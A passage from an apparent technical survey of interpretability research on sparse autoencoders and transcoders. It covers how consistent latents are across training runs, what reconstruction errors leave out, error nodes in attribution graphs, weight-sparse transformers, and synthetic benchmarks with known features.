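Changing the dictionary size changes the method, so we should expect some change in the latents. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights, is a stricter test. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size.

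Paulo and Belrose got a much lower figure. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it once on the directions the latents detect and once on the directions they write. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

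By this definition, only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That percentage fell more and more slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

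Latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but many orphans were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would not have found the latent for country names.

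The contrast with the 94 per cent seems to come largely from the type and size of SAE. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Leask and colleagues used a penalty on activity instead, and many of their dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when they used SAEs of that older kind, and less as dictionaries grew. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

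### A score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that this is too pessimistic, and that high consistency is attainable with the right kind of SAE and the right settings. Their measure compares two dictionaries of $n$ latents, whose written directions are $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $a'_1,\dots,a'_n$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac1n\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_{\sigma(i)}|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert}.$$

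Here $\sigma$ is a one-to-one pairing of the latents, and the Hungarian algorithm again finds the best one. The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between two paired latents. The score is the average of this value over the best pairing, so a score of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions, up to sign.

Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, whereas two sets of random directions would score at most about 0.15 in the Pythia setting. The SAE scores are compatible with the 42 per cent. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.80 although only half the latents passed the threshold of 0.7. In the Pythia dictionaries, about 17 per cent of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58, and a language model judged the labels of those pairs to have little in common. Song and colleagues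 also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. This is reasonable for showing what is attainable, but it is weak evidence about the SAEs that most researchers use.

They argue theoretically that sparsity can make a dictionary unique even when it has more directions than dimensions. Suppose that no vector can be written in two ways as a sum of $k$ directions from the dictionary, that the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, and that the data contain enough different combinations. Then any two dictionaries that satisfy these conditions are the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions. SAEs on language models don't rebuild activations perfectly, so they don't fully meet the theorem's conditions.

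Disagreement between two runs of an SAE doesn't prove that either missed the true features. Song and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 features. Its latents matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but the latents from two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several could represent the same feature almost equally well, and different runs used different ones.

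Consistency also depends on how often a latent is active. In Pythia, the rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, latents recurred in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few were close to that average. About half recurred in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none.

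The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared removing a number of stable latents from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

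They also compared types of SAE. The table gives the variance in the activations that each explains, with the percentages of latents that recur in at most 5 per cent and at least 95 per cent of runs. (JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold of activity for each latent.)

| Type | Latents active at once | Explained variance | Almost never recur | Almost always recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
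| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but the least accurate. Allowing a TopK SAE more active latents makes it more accurate but less stable. An SAE can apparently gain stability by leaving out the parts of the activations that are hard to identify consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling the latents from many runs, building a new dictionary from those that recurred most, and training it briefly. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

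Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with ReLU SAEs scoring only 0.47 on Pythia. They attribute this to many rarely active latents, which lower the average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on twice as many tokens and used an extra training term to revive inactive latents, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence so far doesn't establish that either type is more reproducible in general.

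### Similar scores from different latents

An SAE's usual test scores don't show whether its latents are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data did almost as well as the reference SAEs at reconstruction and at finding a given concept in a single latent. On several other tests, including the accuracy of automatic labels, more data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

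The results for the latents were different. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent, and also reported how often the two pairings agreed on a partner, regardless of how similar the paired latents were. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents per token instead of the number on each token.

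| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Agreement on a partner is weak evidence by itself that two latents have the same role. In one pair with a moderate cosine similarity, one latent was for medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

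This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, the figures may be higher than they would be for independent runs.

A dictionary that shares 2 per cent of its latents with another can thus do about as well on some standard tests. This is partly a fault of the tests, as with Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, but it also means that a good score can't justify a claim about any particular latent. More data won't necessarily make two runs find the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs will converge as the data grow, but their proof assumes that a single dictionary is best for the training objective, so it doesn't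 apply if several are equally good.

### Artefacts or alternative descriptions

Unstable latents could be artefacts of training, or the activations could have several correct descriptions, with each run finding one of them.

The stable latents, at least, are not just products of the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score highly. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one when label scores may not.

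Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for the unstable latents. They made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features whose directions all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run covered the same plane with a different set of directions.

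In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupy a smaller space than the stable ones, and roughly the same space in every run. This is limited evidence, because the space has an effective size of about 60 per cent of all the dimensions, so any direction would lie partly inside it. It is better evidence that a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE did about as well on SAEs from other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

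A third possibility is that the model has far more features than any dictionary can hold, and each run learns a different selection. The readable orphans fit this explanation well. But it implies that larger dictionaries should overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. The explanation can hold only if the extra latents represent increasingly rare features, which Song and colleagues' results on frequency make plausible.

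If an unstable latent is one of many possible directions in a plane, its label may still describe something that is really in the activations, which is the weakest claim about these latents. The strongest claim, that the latent is one of the network's own units, would be false, because no part of the network corresponds to that direction rather than to its neighbours. The plane would be a better candidate for a unit. An orphan could be one of the network's own units only if the selection account is correct.

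Finding the same latents in two runs doesn't establish the strongest claim about them, because runs with the same objective share its biases. If combining "blue" and "square" into one latent lowers the training loss, it does so for every seed, and every run may learn the combined latent. Every run may also learn a "lion" latent that has absorbed the letter L, for the same reason.

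## What is lost when a model is rebuilt from readable pieces

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activity accurately while using few latents at a time, and these two goals conflict. None of its latents account for the activity it fails to reconstruct. Replacement models can lose more because they substitute learned pieces in many layers at once.

### The price of sparsity

The older kind of SAE, with a ReLU encoder, learns by minimising

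$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The sum is the total activity of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. This sum stands in for L0, the number of latents active at once. Gradient descent can't lower L0 directly, because a small change in a latent's activity usually doesn't change that number.

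This penalty distorts even the simplest case. Suppose an activation contains one feature, of strength $a$, and the SAE has a latent that points exactly along it. If the latent's activity is $z$, the loss is

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

For a feature of true strength $a$ and reconstructed strength $z \ge 0$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ has slope $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the loss is lowest at $z = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1.0 is reconstructed as 0.8, because the loss there is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 at the correct value. A feature of strength 0.15 is reconstructed as 0.

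TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ most active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked this by fixing which latents were active and searching for the activity values that gave the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones. A weak feature can still disappear from a TopK SAE if $k$ other latents are more active.

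Allowing more active latents makes the reconstruction more accurate but has mixed effects on readability, so sparsity is only a rough proxy for readability. Gao and colleagues found that as more latents were allowed to be active, simple token patterns became worse at predicting when a latent was active, but the latents became better at recognising known concepts, and ablating one affected fewer output tokens. These trends no longer held when the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions.

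### Measuring what is missing

With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation, the formula for explained variance is

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained counts all variation equally, whether or not the rest of the model uses it. For example, activations might vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, while later layers use only the second. A sparse autoencoder that reproduces only the first direction would then score 0.99 despite removing everything the later layers use, while one that reproduces only the second would score 0.01 and leave the output unchanged.

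According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve a model's outputs instead of its activations. These SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions than SAEs trained to preserve activations with the same number of active latents. They also devoted fewer latents to a high-variance direction that has hardly any effect on the output after the first token.

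*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a replacement model for Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, built from a small share of the original's own neurons. Without further training, these neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than a constant average would. The researchers then trained a matrix to adjust each pruned layer's output. This brought the next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Extra terms reduced that error without bringing the probabilities any closer.

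Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The result also weakens one argument for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on both measures, but they had made no adjustment of this kind. The result doesn't show that the neurons are easier to read.

Reconstruction scores also depend on what they compare the error with. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes sparse replacements for both the MLP and the attention layers of a chess model. In every layer, the average length of the error was below 0.3 of the average length of the original output, and explained variance was above 0.6. Explained variance can be that low when the error is relatively short because it compares the error only with the part of the output that varies. If every output has a constant part of length 3 and a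 varying part of length 1 at right angles to it, an error of length 0.6 is about 19 per cent of the output's length, but the explained variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

L0 has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but we would learn nothing from its latents about how the activations are organised.

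Researchers measure the effect on the model by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. The added cross-entropy loss is the resulting increase in the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. This average can change very little when the model loses a rare ability. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and losing it adds 5 to the loss on those tokens, the average rises by only 0.0005.

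It is also hard to tell whether a given increase is large. Many papers therefore compare it with the effect of setting the activations to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}$ is the original model's loss, and the other two are its losses with zeros and with the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0.

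This comparison is very lenient, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model. If zeroing raises the loss from 2 to 12, an SAE that recovers 98.2 per cent of the difference still adds 0.18 to the loss. Although 0.18 is small next to 10, a large model may need a great deal of extra training to lower its loss by that much.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train a language model, an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted. Their SAE with 16 million latents, trained on one layer of GPT-4, recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss on the zero-ablation scale. But inserting its reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute.

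The compute figure gives a better sense of how much is lost, but it requires comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. It also averages over tokens, so it doesn't show which abilities got worse. The measure doesn't seem to be widely used, and the figure for GPT-4 is now more than two years old. Recent papers still use the zero-ablation scale. Some of Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs, for example, recover 94 to 98 per cent of the loss, but with roughly 1,100 to 2,000 latents active at once, several times as many as in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs.

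### What the errors contain

A larger dictionary should eventually recover any features that the SAE hasn't yet learned, but some error may remain however large the dictionary gets. As Gao and colleagues made their SAEs larger, the error fell along a smooth curve, which fitted the data much better when they assumed that some error would always remain. They suggest that activations may have other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse list of directions can't capture.

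Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors directly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They defined the error as $e = x - \hat{x}$ and looked for the matrix $B$ that brings $Bx$ as close as possible to $e$. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error.

A missing feature would tend to show up in the linear error. If its direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, a fixed matrix can pick out its contribution to $x$, which is the part the SAE left out. The linear error explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage can't fully explain the linear error, because shrinkage alone would make it point in the same direction as $x$, and its cosine with $x$ was only about 0.5.

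The linear error was smaller in larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as one would expect if they learn more features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAE size increased, as long as the number of active latents stayed about the same. It fell somewhat in some other layers, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger and smaller SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

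Engels and colleagues then trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors of an SAE for which the two were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. This modest difference fits their view that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. A stronger method for choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

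The model uses what is in these errors, since adding back either part improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee (2024) found that they damaged predictions more than random errors of the same size. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the comparison errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. Purely random errors may be an unfair comparison because many of them point in directions the model is insensitive to.

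Claims about latents and their roles leave out part of the activations. This part affects the output, and larger dictionaries may never fully capture it. Arora and colleagues emphasise that neurons avoid this problem because together they make up the original computation and need no error term.

### Error nodes and frozen attention

A small error in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so errors can build up when researchers replace every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million latents, averaged 88 active per token, and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. A transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, averaged 235 active per token, and had an error of 21.7 per cent.

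With its MLP layers replaced, the small model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, the test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The match rate might be higher on ordinary text, but the replacement model got half of these prompts wrong.

A transcoder's output can differ from that of the MLP layer it replaces, so researchers add correction terms when they study a single prompt. If the layer's real output along some direction is 5 and the transcoder's is 4, they add an error node that supplies the missing 1. The error node stays at 1 even when a researcher changes an earlier latent. If the real layer would then give 8 and the transcoder gives 6, the corrected model gives 7 instead of 8.

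An error node in the resulting graph affects later nodes, but nothing leads into it, so its own value is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with two scores. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes. Higher is better, unlike in the circuit measure with the same name. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt.

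The difference between completeness and the share of influence that leads back to the prompt grows with the number of steps. If every step in a chain gets 10 per cent of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but after five steps that share is only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

For one example, a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Kind of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
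|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39 per cent of the influence on the answer began at error nodes. Cross-layer and separate transcoders have similar completeness, but cross-layer ones allow shorter paths, so errors can enter at fewer points. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones.

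The graphs are also too large to read without pruning, and pruning loses more of the explanation. In a graph for completing an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27, when removed nodes are counted as errors.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed the model picking up the letter B from the correct option, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that step worked by directing attention. They say the method is essentially useless in many such cases. Sparse replacements for attention layers, like those in the chess model, are one possible remedy.

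### Two trade-offs

Reducing either reconstruction error or L0 tends to increase the other, but researchers can reduce both at once. In Haiku, both fell as the cross-layer transcoders grew. A more accurate replacement does not necessarily work more like the model, because there is a separate trade-off between how readable an account is and how closely its steps match the model's own.

When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the small model and its corrected replacement in the same way, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but agreement got much worse over the following layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstructed better, showed signs of slightly worse agreement in the direction of the effects and much worse agreement in their size. The mismatch in size may arise because the normalisation factors are frozen and can no longer compensate for a change.

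A narrower test gave better results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier latent in the original model. The graphs are therefore useful for predicting effects over a short distance, but this test is easier than it looks because the setup almost guarantees that direct connections will pass. A better test is whether the graph predicts the indirect effects that follow.

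Shortening a path can make it easier to read but less faithful to the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the transcoders for separate layers showed a path of seven steps, all through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into latents in the first layer, which also reduced the influence of error nodes. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another, and the shorter graph left this out. If the original model has the same loop, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model works, despite its better score.

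Optimising for the output carries a similar risk. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve a model's outputs. These SAEs degraded the model's predictions less, but the computation took different paths through later layers. Their latents also varied between random seeds. Olah's memorising transcoder is an extreme case of the same problem.

Describing the pieces in readable terms loses further information. Paulo and Belrose had mostly negative results when they replaced latents' activity with predictions made from labels. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, using automatically generated token patterns with wildcards as explanations. The model's loss was lower with predictions from these patterns than with predictions based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, but that is a weak baseline.

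### Unfamiliar inputs

If a simplified model uses different steps from the original, the two may agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The models had to predict the right closing bracket, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

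Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that determine which positions the second attention layer attends to. In one version, they kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most across the training data. On bracket patterns seen in training, four dimensions out of 32 were enough to match nearly all of the original model's predictions. On unseen patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so directions with little variation in the training data can still be essential for new inputs.

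Another simplification made the attention layer use only the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted mixture of tokens. The simplified model behaved like the original except on nesting deeper than any in the training data, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Studying the simplified models would make the original seem worse at unseen patterns, and better at deep nesting, than it is.

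Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models trained to predict characters in Java code. The simplified models were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, and they suggest that it matters most where the model has to use one feature in a precise way.

These experiments didn't use SAEs or transcoders, but both also learn their pieces from a particular dataset. Later evidence about transcoders is less systematic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They also warn that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the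 original model's and fail on other inputs.

Transcoders are trained on the original model's activations, but in an uncorrected replacement model they receive activations that earlier transcoders have distorted. Even ordinary prompts therefore produce inputs unlike those in their training data.

### Models trained to be readable

One way to avoid these substitutions is to train a model whose neurons are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most weights set to zero, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

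Sparse models were compared with ordinary, dense ones on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, a search was run for the smallest circuit that reached a target accuracy when everything outside it was mean-ablated. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense models' circuits. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

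The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in an early layer has a positive value on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the value of the second to choose the matching mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, nine connections and no error term.

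Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which suggests that the model will fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. Predicting this new failure was a much harder test of the explanation than reproducing familiar outputs.

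For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser makes the model easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Increasing the total size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect this approach to produce frontier models.

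The neurons aren't always readable. Some neurons in the circuits respond to one thing across all the training data, but others don't, and in harder tasks concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. The researchers chose the three circuits they examined by hand because those circuits looked simple. Even in these circuits, the nodes have connections that the task doesn't use. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

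*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the approach to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. This is encouraging for sparse models, but it doesn't show that a dense model contains the same parts in a mixed-up form.

Gao and colleagues began to address that question by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations to and from those of a dense model. They changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A similar change for another task had a weaker effect. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse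 model's activations, so the translation can lose information as other SAEs do.

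## Evidence from networks whose true parts are known

The true parts of an ordinary language model are unknown, so a decomposition cannot be checked against them. Researchers instead choose a set of parts, build a dataset or a network out of them, run a decomposition method on the result and see how many of the parts it finds. Song and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with 80 artificial features.

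### Features hidden in artificial data

Korznikov and colleagues, who trained the partly random SAEs, also made a larger artificial dataset. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are present at once. The SAEs had favourable settings, with as many latents as there were features and as many active at once. A feature counts as recovered if some latent writes a direction that has a cosine above 0.8 with it.

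The test covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of its dictionary, each to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages the smallest portion to hold the most general features.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

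An SAE tends to learn frequent features rather than rare ones because its training loss is an average over the data. If a feature is present in a fraction $p_i$ of the vectors, a latent that reproduces it perfectly can lower the average squared error by only about $p_i c_i^2$. The most common features are present in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so a latent for one of the most common can lower the error roughly 20,000 times as much. The most common 8 per cent of the features account for about 55 per cent of all the activity in the data, and the rarer half for less than 1 per cent, so an SAE could miss the rarer half completely and its explained variance would hardly change.

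Three types of SAE failed even when all features were equally common, so frequency can't explain those failures. A likelier reason is that wrong directions can reconstruct these vectors quite well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so using that direction removes about 12 per cent of the squared error. Repeating this on the remainder, for 20 steps in total, removes roughly nine-tenths of the error, even though none of the directions is related to the vector's features. An SAE's encoder chooses its latents more crudely, all at once, but training can adjust their directions to partly compensate.

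TopK's success shows that the data did contain enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit of 20 active latents allows fewer other solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, because partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as trained ones on real activations. This is weak evidence, since their own results suggest that the standard tests on real activations can't be used to distinguish true features from false ones.

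### Features that depend on one another

Features in real text are related. A passage about a golden retriever is also about a dog, and it probably isn't about a bird. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger dataset with such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at once. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be present together. Features also vary in frequency and have other, weaker correlations with one another.

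The researchers trained SAEs with fewer latents (4,096) than there were features, because they expect any SAE for a real model to have too few as well. They matched each latent to its most similar feature and used an F1 score to measure how well the latent's activity indicated that the feature was present. F1 is high only if the latent is active on most of the feature's appearances and rarely active otherwise. The best SAEs, of the Matryoshka type, scored about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So linear rules can extract the features from the activations more accurately than these SAEs do.

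An SAE's encoder can be better at reconstruction but worse at finding the true features. One type of SAE, called Matching Pursuit, chooses its latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. These SAEs explained the most variance but were poor at finding the true features. This weakness was expected, because the same procedure let random directions rebuild a vector. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other types explained less variance.

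Such tests are less reliable for ranking types of SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, using the settings from their tests on their own dataset. With 20 latents active, the average cosine between each true feature and the nearest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka SAEs, the lowest of the four, and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, but they found that Matryoshka matched the true directions better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the reverse of Korznikov and colleagues' order. The two groups measured similarity slightly differently and used different training settings, and at least one of these differences affected the results more than the type of SAE did.

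### The absolute-value layer

Artificial activations can test an SAE, because an SAE only has to describe activations. Testing a transcoder requires a known computation. Olah's absolute-value layer is a very simple one, with two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, for each input. A transcoder finds these neurons on random data, but it learns a memorising latent once the input $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$ is repeated often enough. That latent adds

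$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this latent's activity is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. On $p$ that is 1, so the latent writes the correct answer, $(1,1,1,0,\dots)$, by itself. If one of the three inputs is missing, it is off.

The memorising latent makes the account of $p$ sparser only if the three ordinary latents stay off on $p$, and Olah found that they had rotated to do this. A latent such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3)$ would work, because it gives 1 when $x_1$ is 1 and the other two are zero, and 0 on $p$. It wrongly gives ½ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_3$ is zero, but this rarely happens if most inputs are zero. Memorising one input has therefore also distorted latents that were correct before.

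Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strongly training favoured sparsity. Language models probably memorise some inputs, and a faithful transcoder should then memorise them too, so a memorising latent isn't always a mistake.

The outputs on $p$ are right, but their slopes are wrong. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of these slopes, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ for each small unit of change in input $j$. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the true layer and the memorising latent have the Jacobians

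$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the layer gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$ and the latent gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$.

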